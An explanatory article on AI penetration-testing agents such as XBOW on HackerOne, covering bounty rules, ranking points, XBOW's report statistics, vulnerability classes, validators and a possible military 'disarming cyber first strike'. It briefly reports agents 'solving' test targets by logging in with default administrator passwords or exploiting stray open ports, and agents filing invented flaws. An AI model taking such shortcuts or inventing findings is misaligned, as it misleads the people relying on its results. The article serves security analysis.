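# Autonomous penetration-testing agents on bug-bounty platforms, and whether their results carry over to military systems

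## How bug bounties, penetration tests and testing agents work

An autonomous penetration-testing agent, or testing agent, is a program that searches computer systems for security flaws and tries to break in through them. It runs a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a loop with hacking tools. The model plans a step, acts on the target, reads the result and plans again, without step-by-step human direction. Testing agents drew wide attention in 2025, when XBOW, built by a company of the same name, reached first place in the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems. HackerOne ranks those outsiders by points. Whether success there carries over to military networks is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what the points measure.

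### Flaws, exploits and tests

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's records. An exploit is a working method for using the flaw, such as a program or a specially written message to a server. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit because outsiders cannot reach the code that contains them.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits before a fix exists. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that most of the 15 vulnerabilities on a list of those attackers routinely exploited in 2023 began as zero-days, CIR Magazine reported in *NCSC cyber warning over zero-day vulnerabilities*. The term best fits software that many organisations run, where the vendor's fix has to reach every user. Many of the flaws bounty hunters find are local to one company, such as a flaw in its own website, and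 disappear once that company repairs them.

In a penetration test, an organisation has people attack its own systems within agreed limits and report how far they got. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* divides the work into planning and reconnaissance, scanning, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting. Post-exploitation means working out what an intruder could do after the first break-in, including what data they could take and which other machines they could reach. Bounty hunters normally stop and write up a flaw once they have shown that it works, so bounty records contain little about post-exploitation.

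Tests differ in how much the testers know about the target beforehand. In black-box testing, they know only what the target is, as an outside attacker would. In white-box testing, they also get the source code and other internal documents. In grey-box testing, they get something in between, such as an ordinary user's login. The XBOW researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt noted in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025) that source code helps testing agents too. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the company's developers gave their agent the code when they tried it on open-source projects, then took it to HackerOne to see how it would perform in black-box testing.

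### Bounties, disclosure programmes and scope

A bug-bounty programme is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report valid flaws in listed systems. A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) invites the same sort of report, usually without payment. US federal civilian agencies may add bounties to their VDPs but must fund the rewards themselves, according to the *VDP Platform Bug Bounty Fact Sheet* (2024) from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A VDP also normally offers safe harbour, which HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* defines as an assurance that finders will not face penalties or legal action.

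According to HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP*, disclosure programmes tend to cover more systems than bug bounties but attract less attention, largely because they do not pay. New testers, whether people or agents, can therefore expect less competition there.

Every programme has a scope, the list of systems that outsiders may test. For each system, the organisation decides whether to accept reports and whether to pay for them. HackerOne's *Defining Scope* says that hunters cannot submit reports on systems marked as excluded. Programmes also restrict methods. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* allows a hunter to run one scan against one host but not to send 65,000 requests in two minutes. Some programmes ban automatic scanners, and one of these removed XBOW.

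HackerOne has had rules for AI since February 2025, when its co-founder Michiel Prins set them out in *Welcome, Hackbots*. "Hackbot" is the company's word for AI assistants and agents that look for flaws, from tools that help a human hunter to testing agents such as XBOW. Under the 2025 rules, the human operator is responsible for the hackbot's conduct and collects any bounty. A hackbot may not work fully autonomously, because a person must investigate and confirm each finding before submitting it. Its record on HackerOne is therefore partly the work of the people who check its findings.

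### From report to ranking

Suppose a hunter notices that a retailer's website will show any customer's order to anyone who changes a number in the web address. The hunter fills in a form, picks the affected system from the scope list and describes the flaw. The report starts out as "new". If the retailer uses HackerOne's screening service, HackerOne's analysts first test the claim and filter out invalid and duplicate reports, as one analyst describes in HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*. If the report passes, the retailer's own staff check it again. The software company GitLab, for example, tells its staff in its *HackerOne Process* to "trust but verify" the analysts' validation, set a severity and copy the report into its own tracker before marking it "triaged".

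The main outcomes, with the points that each one brings the hunter, come from HackerOne's *Report States* and HackerOne's *Reputation*:

| Status | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged | The organisation accepts the flaw as real but has not fixed it | +7 |
| Resolved | The organisation has fixed the flaw | The hunter keeps the 7 |
| Duplicate | Someone reported the flaw earlier, or the organisation knew of it | −5 to +2, depending on the earlier report |
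| Informative | The information is correct but calls for no action | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible security problem | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate flaw, or is abusive or advertising | −10 |

A report is valid if the organisation accepts that it describes a real flaw, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) draws on 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in bounties from the year to June 2026. The average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62 over two years, but the number of valid reports still open grew by 131%.

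The severity levels are none, low, medium, high and critical. HackerOne's *Severity* explains that hunters either choose a level by judgement or calculate it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard. The organisation can then cap the rating according to how much the affected system matters to it. A flaw in a page that only displays advertising might never be rated critical, whatever a hunter can do to the page. A critical rating therefore describes the harm to one organisation through one system, and two critical flaws may have little in common.

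Reputation is the running total of points, and every hunter starts with 100. A valid report earns 7 points, and a bounty adds a bonus of 10, 15, 25 or 50. HackerOne sets the bonus by comparing the payment with the programme's average bounty, so $1,000 can be worth 50 points from a company that usually pays $200 but only 10 from one that usually pays $10,000. Volume counts for a lot under these rules, since four reports with the smallest bonus earn 68 points, while one with the largest earns 57.

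Because the reputation total mixes quantity with quality, the platform also publishes two averages, defined in HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*. Signal is the average number of points per report, from −10 to 7, and shows how often a hunter's reports are valid. Impact is the average number of points per bounty, from 0 to 50, and is a proxy for severity. In HackerOne's example, two hunters have 141 points each, but one has a Signal of 4.6 and the other 2.09. They would tie on a ranking by reputation, even though the hunter with the lower Signal files far more unsuccessful reports.

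The main leaderboard ranks hunters by reputation over a chosen period. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* also describes boards that count only the points earned from high and critical flaws, from one type of flaw or system, or by newcomers. The country boards, including the US one that XBOW topped, rank by reputation gained but include only hunters who have chosen to list their country. Viewers can filter for bounty programmes, disclosure programmes or both.

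XBOW took first place when HackerOne still ranked companies and individuals on one leaderboard. HackerOne separated them in August 2025, a change Prins explains in HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*. Since May 2026, HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) have required companies to identify themselves. AI agents have no separate registration, according to HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts*. A person who runs an agent alone is still listed among the individuals, so the leaderboards cannot show how much of the work AI agents do.

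### Inside a testing agent

A test begins when someone gives the agent a web address. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that the operator may also provide information such as login details, and that people are otherwise involved mainly at the end, when they check the findings. The agent first maps the site, listing its pages, input fields and login steps. XBOW reports that the map in one engagement had 530 endpoints (addresses at which a server accepts requests), while the customer expected 15 to 30.

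A coordinating program divides this map among agents. XBOW uses many short-lived agents, each assigned one part of the site, one vulnerability class (a family of flaws with the same kind of cause) and a fixed number of steps, according to CodeAnt AI's *XBOW features*.

Each agent then makes a guess, sends a request to test it, reads the reply and decides what to try next. In a case published by XBOW (2026), the agent found that a site stored customers' postal addresses on numbered pages, and guessed that the site might not check who was requesting them. It requested other customers' pages, and the server refused. The agent then tried again without logging in, and the server sent the page, apparently because the site checked permissions only for logged-in customers.

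The last step is to prove that the flaw exists, since a language model can easily report one that does not. In an example from XBOW (2025), the agent tested a site for a suspected SQL injection flaw, which would let visitors send commands to the site's database through their input. An ordinary request took 0.126 seconds, one that told the database to pause for five seconds took 5.125, and one with a fifteen-second pause took 15.131. The agent then passed the finding to a validator, an automatic check that confirms a claimed flaw from evidence the agent supplies. Engineers at Cloudflare also say that even a minimal bug-finding system needs a separate validator that cannot file findings of its own.

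A conventional vulnerability scanner also sends requests and reads replies, but it runs tests that its makers wrote in advance and lists the known weaknesses it recognises. In the postal-address case, a scanner would have moved on after the refusal unless somebody had already written the second test. Dolan-Gavitt points out that an agent can adapt, for example when a site accepts input only in an unusual encoding. Agents also introduce a new kind of error, which is to report invented flaws that look real. HackerOne was receiving more of these reports by mid-2025, Prins wrote in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*.

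### Products and the networks they attack

The commercial products of 2025 and 2026 differ most in what they attack. XBOW tests web applications and APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Horizon3.ai's NodeZero is best known for attacking internal networks, where it starts from one machine inside an organisation and looks for routes to the others. According to *Agentic pentesting comparison*, a marketing piece by Strobes, Aikido covers web applications and APIs, Strobes covers those as well as internal networks and cloud systems, and XBOW has no dedicated test for internal networks. HackerOne, which keeps the rankings, now sells an "Agentic Pentest" too, according to its help centre, so it competes with some of the firms it ranks.

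Other tools leave a person in charge. Shift adds a language model to Caido, a program hackers use to inspect and alter web traffic, and PortSwigger now lets AI models control its rival program, Burp Suite. Alias Robotics offers CAI, a free kit for building agents. The company behind XBOW also leaves a person in charge when the target is harder. It reports that in October 2026 one of its researchers and a group of agents combined three previously unknown flaws in the Chrome browser into a complete break-in within six days, and that Google paid $250,000 for it.

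In a network attack, lateral movement means going from one compromised machine to others on the same or connected networks. A segmented network is split into zones with controlled traffic between them, and both MITRE's *Network Segmentation* and NSA's *Zero Trust Network Environment Pillar* recommend segmentation to restrict lateral movement. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks, though under the definition in CISA's *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms* (2020), people can still carry data across by hand.

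Strategists follow these results because a program that quickly finds unknown flaws in a company's systems might also find them in an adversary's. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI*, a government warning from 2026, says that attackers increasingly use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The most far-reaching claim is that a state with a large lead in AI could launch a surprise cyberattack that leaves its victim unable to retaliate, known as a disarming cyber first strike. Such an attack would have to get through segmented and air-gapped military networks, whereas HackerOne awards points for flaws found in systems whose owners invited the search.

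## XBOW's record on HackerOne in 2025

### From eleventh place to first

XBOW began submitting reports on HackerOne in September 2024. By February 2025 it had filed 65, including 20 critical findings, and ranked eleventh in the US, according to a company statement that Prins quoted when he announced the rules for hackbots. The company was still developing the agent then and said it had only "played around" with bug bounties.

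On 24 June 2025 XBOW announced that it had reached first place in the US on HackerOne. In *Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights*, de Moor (2025) wrote that the agent had outperformed every human participant, and also announced $75 million of new funding and the product's general release. The claim refers to HackerOne's US table for the second quarter of 2025, which a reader identified in the Hacker News discussion *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*. Prins later confirmed that XBOW had topped the US leaderboard "measured by reputation". TechSpot put its reputation score nearly 25% above its closest human competitor's.

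The US table that XBOW led in June left out hunters in other countries, such as India and Britain, and Americans who leave their country blank. Some news coverage missed this distinction. For example, Help Net Security's *XBOW’s AI reached the top ranks on HackerOne*, a report on the funding, said that XBOW ranked first on the global leaderboard.

Prins's confirmation covers only the US. XBOW made the worldwide claim itself in August, when its head of security, Waisman (2025), wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the agent had reached first place globally for the second quarter shortly before the Black Hat security conference. Waisman did not explain why the agent reached first place weeks after the quarter had ended, or specify whether he meant the old combined ranking or the separate one for companies, which HackerOne introduced at about the same time.

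Waisman also announced that XBOW would stop trying to climb the leaderboard and concentrate on paying customers, who would run the agent on new software before releasing it. The company would keep using HackerOne to try out experimental features.

### What happened to the reports

XBOW published a breakdown of its submissions with the June announcement. It gave the total as nearly 1,060, but the categories add up to 1,044.

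| Status in June 2025 | Reports | Share of decided reports |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 15% |
| Triaged | 303 | 34% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 23% |
| Informative | 209 | 24% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 4% |
| Pending review by the organisation | 125 | not decided |
| New | 33 | not decided |

Organisations had accepted 433 (49%) of the 886 decided reports, counting resolved and triaged reports as accepted. The decided reports include some that XBOW withdrew itself. Another 158 reports were undecided. If organisations accepted all of these, the acceptance rate across all 1,044 reports would be 57%. If they accepted none, it would be 41%.

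In the same post XBOW wrote that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real and actionable security issue. This contradicts its own figures, in which 453 reports were classed as duplicate, informative or not applicable. XBOW may have meant its internal checks. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW had validated every bug it reported, and that its false-positive rate ran from 0 to 10% depending on the type of flaw. An XBOW researcher who posts as moyix wrote in the Hacker News discussion that every report came with executable proof. Such proof can show that a flaw exists, but an organisation may still have reasons to reject the report.

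The most common reason for rejecting a report of a real flaw is that somebody else reported the flaw first, though the second hunter may have found it independently. HackerOne also lets organisations mark reports as duplicates when a single repair fixes several reported problems. A duplicate report of a real flaw is as good evidence of an agent's ability as an original, since an attacker does not need to be the first to find the flaw. But a report that repeats an earlier invalid one is also a duplicate, and XBOW did not say how many of its 208 duplicates were of that kind. If all 208 described real flaws, the share of decided reports describing real flaws would rise from 49% to 72%.

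The 209 informative reports are harder to interpret. XBOW said that many of them went to programmes that do not accept flaws in other companies' software, or that exclude certain vulnerability classes. HackerOne's definition also covers known risks that an organisation has decided to accept. Those flaws may be real, but a report also becomes informative if its author leaves a request for more information unanswered for 30 days, so the category can include claims that nobody reproduced. Counting every duplicate and every informative report as real would bring the share to 96%. The true figure lies between 49% and 96%, a range that cannot be narrowed from the published counts.

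XBOW's staff withdrew most of the 36 reports in the "not applicable" category. HackerOne deducts five points from a hunter if the organisation rejects such a report, but none if the hunter withdraws it first.

HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) counted 84,900 valid reports across the platform in the year to June 2025, so XBOW's 433 came to about 0.5% of a year's total. The same publication found that 49% of all hackbot submissions were valid. Autonomous agents submitted just over 560 valid reports in all, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’*. XBOW alone could account for three-quarters of them, so the 49% figure is probably not independent support for XBOW's rate.

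A better comparison is with hunters in general. In an April press release, HackerOne (2026) said that it had confirmed about 25% of the findings on its platform as exploitable and that this rate had held steady. Organisations accepted XBOW's reports at about twice that rate. HackerOne's test for exploitability may be stricter than an organisation's test for accepting a report, and XBOW could choose which programmes to enter. Still, the comparison suggests that XBOW's checks removed many invalid findings of the kind other hunters submit.

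### How serious the flaws were

XBOW also gave severity ratings for its reports from the 90 days before the announcement: 54 critical (6%), 242 high (27%), 524 medium (59%) and 65 low (7%). These 885 reports, about ten a day, made up more than four-fifths of all it had filed. In the earlier batch of 65 reports, 31% were critical. The agent rose from eleventh place to first mainly by filing many more reports, most of them about less serious flaws.

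Even so, a third of XBOW's 885 ratings were high or critical, compared with 28% across HackerOne as a whole (23,700 of 84,900 valid reports in the year to June 2025). This suggests that XBOW's findings were slightly more serious than average.

The two sets of figures cover different kinds of report, though. Organisations had accepted only 433 of XBOW's reports since the start, so at least 452 of the 885 ratings belong to reports they had not accepted. XBOW attributed the ratings to the programme owners, but hunters normally propose a severity when they file a report, and an organisation has little reason to correct it if it is about to close the report. XBOW did not publish the severities of its accepted reports separately, so the share of serious flaws among them could be higher or lower than a third.

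### The part played by unpaid programmes

According to XBOW, most of the 303 triaged reports came from disclosure programmes that acknowledged the flaw but did not fix it. HackerOne awards ranking points for reports to most unpaid programmes, but not to those it calls Essential VDPs. At 7 points each, the triaged reports could have earned XBOW up to 2,121 points, compared with 910 for the 130 that organisations had fixed. Bounties would have added bonus points, but XBOW did not publish its bounties.

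Its success rate seems to have varied widely between programmes. A user in the Hacker News discussion found from the agent's HackerOne profile that Disney, which does not pay bounties, had accepted 22 of the 24 XBOW reports it had closed. AT&T, which pays up to $5,000, had accepted 3 of 43. One explanation is that money attracts skilled hunters, who have already found the easier flaws at AT&T. Other users pointed out that Disney's programme covers far more systems and that AT&T's rules disqualify more kinds of finding. Two programmes are too few to decide between these explanations, but the contrast makes the overall rate of 49% a poor guide to how the agent would do against any one organisation.

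### What people did, and what it cost

XBOW described its agent as needing no human input, which is fair for the search itself if, as the company says, the agent found every flaw automatically. People still did a good deal of work around the search. They helped turn the programmes' written rules into a list of permitted systems, because language models could not reliably extract everything from the documents. They also built software that scored possible targets, to direct the agent to promising ones. De Moor told CyberScoop that when the agent needed more than 100 attempts at a task, engineers took that as a sign that the model needed adjusting.

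The security team also reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne's rules required. XBOW did not say how many findings the reviewers rejected. The 49% is therefore the success rate of the agent and its reviewers together, and the agent alone would presumably have done worse. An attacker using such an agent would not need to follow a programme's rules or write reports, but would still have to choose targets and pay for computing.

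De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW had earned less from bounties than it cost to run, although many payments were still outstanding. He called the agent "quite compute intensive and not cheap", and the company limited how long it could spend on each task.

XBOW has not disclosed its bounty income. If each of its 130 resolved reports had earned $1,090, the average HackerOne bounty in the year to June 2025, the total would have been about $142,000. A human penetration test costs around $18,000 on average, according to a figure from de Moor that Futurism repeated, so eight tests would bring in about as much. This helps to explain why the company left the leaderboard for paying customers as soon as it had reached the top. In March 2026 XBOW raised another $120 million at a valuation above $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Security Startup Xbow Now Valued at More Than $1 Billion* (2026).

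### The dispute over the ranking

HackerOne's main criticism was that XBOW had won on quantity. Prins told CyberScoop that such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact, meaning the harm a flaw could do to the organisation. He compared XBOW to hunters who make a living from many small bugs, and cited its score of around 17 as a sign that it concentrated on low- to medium-severity flaws.

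CyberScoop called XBOW's score of 17 a reputation score, but it must be Impact, the average number of bonus points per bounty (at most 50), because XBOW's reputation would have been in the thousands. The possible bonuses are 10, 15, 25 and 50 points, so an average of 17 suggests that most of XBOW's bounties were below the average for the programme that paid them. It does not suggest that the flaws were trivial, since the hunter with the better record in HackerOne's worked example has an Impact of 15.83. The score leaves out unpaid programmes, where XBOW did much of its work.

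Prins explained that the most damaging flaws often lie in a company's procedures. For instance, a customer might be able to claim the same refund twice even though every page of the website works as its programmers intended. A hunter has to understand what the refund process is for to notice the problem. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws agents find vary widely in impact but are all relatively easy to test for and to confirm with a program.

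De Moor disagreed that XBOW found only simple flaws and told CyberScoop that the company would publish more complex examples in the following weeks. The 296 high and critical ratings give him some support, although many of them may belong to reports that organisations never accepted. Both companies also had a financial interest, since XBOW was using the ranking to raise funds and HackerOne sells access to human hunters.

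The other complaint was that a company should not compete with individuals. Prins said HackerOne split the ranking because XBOW had several people and venture capital behind it. Its use of AI was not the deciding factor, he said, because many individual hunters use AI too. HackerOne now lists companies and other groups as "collectives" in a separate ranking. In HackerOne's announcement, Prins added that individuals were still finding most of the high-impact flaws worldwide.

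The ranking is useful evidence that XBOW finds real flaws, because a hunter can come first only by repeatedly submitting reports that many different organisations accept. One participant in the Hacker News discussion called the title of best US hacker "a bit of a marketing gimmick" but still thought the result important. The participant argued that most programmes pay too little to attract leading researchers, so there is a large market for tools that find easy bugs cheaply and raise few false alarms.

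XBOW's HackerOne ranking does not show how often its agent fails. XBOW says it can scan thousands of web applications at the same time, and it gains points wherever it finds something, but the sites where it finds nothing do not appear in its record. The ranking also does not account for how many hours or how much computing a hunter used, so it cannot show whether XBOW was more skilled than the people below it or just searched more sites. The missing failures matter especially for military questions, because an attacker who has to get into one specific network needs to know the chance of success against it, and nobody can work that out from XBOW's points.

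### The platforms since 2025

XBOW's thousand reports were few compared with the number of AI-driven reports that followed. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), by HackerOne's head of operations, describes January 2026 as part of a "human-only submission era" and dates the start of AI-driven volume to February, when more capable models came out. The label is not literally true, since XBOW had been filing reports for more than a year, but hackbots had supplied less than 1% of valid reports in the year to June 2025.

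By the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne was receiving 130% more reports than a year earlier. The increase most affected programmes open to everyone, Lee writes, especially those covering open-source code, because many people run the same AI tools on the same code and report the same flaws. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to its *Agents vs. agents*.

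Accounts of the reports' quality differ. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes a sharp increase in reports that show no real security impact, and mentions that some other organisations had closed their programmes. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that reports were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024 and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". But checking them took up almost all his days and wore him down.

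Organisations responded by making it harder to submit reports and by using AI to read them:

- GitHub now insists on a working demonstration of each flaw and rewards minor findings with branded merchandise instead of cash. In July it divided its programme into a public and a private scheme, as Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes.
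- Node.js, a project that maintains software for running web servers, accepts reports through HackerOne only from newcomers and from hunters with a Signal of at least 1.
- Google froze its bounty programme for open-source software in October, according to Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*.
- HackerOne requires hunters to verify their identity before they report to a bounty programme. Its own agents now deal with close to half of all reports, by closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and other reports that need no action.
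- HackerOne has also set penalties for the misuse of AI, such as reporting invented endpoints. They begin with a final warning and go up to a permanent ban, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026).
- Elastic built an agent that assesses a report for about $2 and agrees with the company's engineers 85% of the time. A person still makes the final decision.

HackerOne's programmes paid $89.1 million in the year to June 2026, 10% more than the year before. Payments in the first half of 2026 were 26% higher than in the first half of 2025, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz (2026) in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*. Sprague expects routine vulnerabilities to earn less as automated tools make them easier to find. Lower payments would hurt anyone who tried to repeat XBOW's 2025 campaign, which lost money even at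 2025 rates.

The number of valid reports rose by only 9% over the same year, from 84,900 to 92,194. This is hard to reconcile with HackerOne's statement in April that submissions had grown by 76% while the share of exploitable findings held steady. The discrepancy may be partly because seven months of the reporting year came before the surge and many of the later reports were still waiting for a decision in June.

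Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. HackerOne found that open valid reports rose by 131% over two years and open critical ones by 123%, even though the average time to resolve a critical flaw fell by 61%. The average can fall while open reports accumulate because it includes only flaws that organisations have fixed. In HackerOne's survey of 111 security leaders, 70% said confirmed findings were reaching them faster than their teams could fix them.

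HackerOne's figures do not show how much of the backlog is due to AI, and the two-year period began well before the surge in reports. XBOW's campaign had already created a backlog in 2025, when organisations had accepted 303 of its reports as real but had not yet fixed the flaws. Anyone else who finds those flaws can exploit them until they are fixed.

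## Which vulnerability classes agents find, and why

The harm those unfixed flaws could do depends on their type. Hackbots filed more than 1,100 reports on HackerOne in the year to June 2025. Williams reports in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that nearly half were valid, and that 78% of the valid ones described cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker run script in the browser of someone visiting a trusted site.

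Hunters in general also report XSS more than any other class, but it makes up a much smaller share of their reports. HackerOne counted 13,197 XSS reports among that year's 84,900 valid reports, or 16%. Of the roughly 560 valid hackbot reports, about 437, or 78%, described XSS. Hackbots therefore supplied about 3% of the platform's valid XSS reports and less than 0.2% of its other valid reports.

These figures mostly reflect one product, since organisations had accepted 433 of XBOW's reports by late June. At least 310 of those 433 (about 70%) described XSS, even assuming that every valid report from the other hackbots did too. The emphasis on XSS could therefore come from how XBOW built and used its agent rather than from a general limit of language models.

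### The main classes

Most of the classes below arise when a program treats text from an outsider as something more powerful, such as a command, a file name or an address. With broken access control and business logic flaws, however, the program reads the input correctly but lets the wrong person do something, or allows a sequence of steps that its designers never considered.

| Class | What goes wrong | Possible harm |
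|---|---|---|
| Reflected XSS | A site copies text from a link into the page it sends back, and the browser runs the text as script | The attacker can act as whoever opens the link, for example by stealing the token that keeps them logged in |
| Stored XSS | A site saves the attacker's script, perhaps in a comment, and sends it to later visitors | The same, but the attacker does not have to send anyone a link |
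| SQL injection | Input becomes part of a command to the site's database | The attacker reads, changes or deletes records |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | The server fetches an address that a visitor chose | The attacker reaches internal systems that are closed to the internet |
| XML external entities (XXE) | A program reading a document in the XML format follows references in it to other files or addresses | The attacker reads files on the server or reaches internal systems |
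| Path traversal | A file name from a visitor leads out of the folder that the site meant to share | The attacker reads passwords, settings or source code |
| Open redirect | A link to a trusted site sends the visitor on to an address that the attacker chose | Fraudulent messages become more convincing |
| Remote code execution (RCE) | The server runs commands that the attacker supplies | The attacker controls the server and can try to reach other machines from it |
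| Broken access control | The site fails to check whether a user may see or change something | The attacker reads or alters other people's data, sometimes with an administrator's powers |
| Business logic flaw | The rules of a process allow something nobody intended | Fraud, such as claiming the same refund twice |

Insecure direct object reference (IDOR) is a common form of broken access control in which changing an identifier in a request brings up somebody else's record. For example, a retailer's website has this flaw if anyone can see another customer's order by changing a number in the address. XBOW's *What Is Insecure Direct Object Reference (IDOR)* (2026) explains that testers can identify these flaws only if they understand who is supposed to have access to what.

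XSS and open redirects act on a visitor's browser, so somebody usually has to open a page before the attacker gains anything. RCE lets the attacker run code on the server. An attacker who wants to get into an organisation's network would normally prefer one RCE flaw to many reflected XSS flaws.

### The Docker Hub study

HackerOne's figures depend on what programmes accept as well as on what agents can find. XBOW also ran a large search outside any bounty programme, with targets from Docker Hub, a public library of images (programs packaged with everything they need to run). Dolan-Gavitt presented the search at the Black Hat conference in August 2025.

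The researchers ranked about 25 million repositories by how likely each was to contain a realistic web application. They used simple signs such as the number of downloads, the date of the last update and the image size. They also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge whether the contents looked like a web application, whether the project was mature and whether the planned attacks made sense against it.

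To keep the results meaningful, the researchers changed default passwords, because agents otherwise "solved" many targets by logging in as the administrator. They exposed only the network ports that each application needed, since the models were good at exploiting other ports left open by accident. They also gave the agents the application's code, which made this a white-box test, unlike the HackerOne campaign.

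They then planted flags, secret strings that an outsider should not be able to read, and ran four kinds of attack against each image, 100 times each: file reading or RCE, SQL injection (if the application used a database), XSS and SSRF.

By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 flaws and had about 650 more issues to report. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them reports. According to his abstract for the talk, XBOW tested thousands of applications. Since the reported and unreported issues total about 824, the agents must have found nothing in most of the applications. Some of those presumably had no flaws of the kinds XBOW looked for, and the study did not measure how many flaws the agents missed.

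Dolan-Gavitt gave the classes as percentages, which convert to these counts:

| Class | Share | Reported flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected XSS | 46.0% | 80 |
| Path traversal | 10.3% | 18 |
| Open redirect | 9.2% | 16 |
| SSRF | 8.0% | 14 |
| XXE | 6.9% | 12 |
| RCE | 6.3% | 11 |
| Stored XSS | 5.7% | 10 |
| File read | 3.4% | 6 |
| Server-side template injection | 1.1% | 2 |
| SQL injection | 0.6% | 1 |
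| Other | 2.3% | 4 |

In server-side template injection, input becomes part of a template that the server executes, which can lead to RCE. The two kinds of XSS make up 90 of the 174 flaws, or 52%. Together with open redirects, 106 of the flaws, or 61%, act on visitors' browsers.

The table reflects what XBOW looked for, so it is not evidence that agents cannot find access-control or business logic flaws. Those flaws are nearly absent because none of the four mass attacks targeted them. An agent did find an authorisation flaw in Redmine, a project-management program, but only after the researchers had planted secrets in it by hand.

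XBOW found only one SQL injection flaw, although it did look for them. Its agents tested for them only on applications with a database, and such flaws may have become rare in the kind of software XBOW selected. HackerOne's valid SQL injection reports fell by 23% in the year to June 2025, to 1,213, or 1.4% of the total. Agents can find these flaws where they exist. In a case from HackerOne's *When Discovery Is Cheap, Validation Is Priceless for Reducing Risk*, a penetration test of a British insurer's application found three, and a further search with AI agents raised the number to 16.

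### Why most alarms are false

A language model can produce thousands of guesses about where a site might be weak, but nearly all of them will be wrong. Asking the model itself to pick out the correct ones gives very high rates of false positives, according to Dolan-Gavitt.

Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive. But 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

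The same arithmetic applies to an agent's guesses. Let p be the share of guesses that are right, s the share of real flaws that a judge recognises, and f the share of wrong guesses that it accepts. The share of accepted findings that are real is then sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). When p is small, this share depends mainly on how f compares with p. If only one guess in 1,000 is right and the judge accepts one wrong guess in 100, about 10 in 11 accepted findings are wrong, even if the judge recognises every real flaw.

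| Guesses that are right | Accuracy of the judge | Accepted findings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 85% | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% |

The table assumes that the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong guesses. Its first row roughly matches the situation of a company reading bounty reports, about a quarter of which may be real. An 85% success rate, like that of Elastic's agent, is useful for sorting reports that hunters have already checked, but far too low for sorting an agent's raw guesses.

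Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If each attack on a secure application has a 1% chance of producing a false alarm, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. XBOW could make 100 attempts per image only because its checking method kept false alarms from accumulating this way.

A model can still be wrong about a vulnerability even when it can run commands and test its own claims. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent seemed to have read the password file on a target's server, but because of a mistake with quotation marks in its command, it had read the file on its own machine instead.

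In 2026, two bounty hunters, Thacker and JD, built an agent, and about 80% of its findings were false. They then added a second AI agent whose only task was to disprove the first one's findings. About 60% of the findings that remained were still false, even though the second agent must have rejected at least 50 of every 80 false findings to bring the share down that far.

### How validators work

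XBOW uses a language model to search for flaws and ordinary code to check whether the flaws it reports are real. For each vulnerability class, a validator requires a particular kind of evidence and tests it the same way every time. The agent can therefore fail any number of times without creating more work for people.

The most reliable validators use planted flags, which are long random strings placed in a file, database or internal server that visitors should not be able to reach. An agent cannot guess the string, so returning it shows that the agent got in. XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* describes a further precaution for customers who plant their own strings. The testing system receives only the string's location and a hash, a kind of fingerprint that cannot be turned back into the string, so the agent cannot find the answer in its instructions.

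Planting a flag requires the owner's cooperation, which a bounty hunter does not have. For some classes, a validator can get its proof from outside:

- For XSS, the agent supplies a web address. The validator opens it in an automated browser and checks that a script ran there and produced an agreed message on the target's own site.
- For an open redirect, the validator checks that the browser starts on the target's site and ends up on a domain that XBOW chose.
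- For cache poisoning, an attacker gets a site to store an error page and serve it to other visitors. The validator sends a normal request ten times to learn what the reply should be, and then checks whether an error caused by one request turns up in the reply to another.
- For SQL injection, the validator repeats the agent's timed requests to the database and measures the pauses itself.

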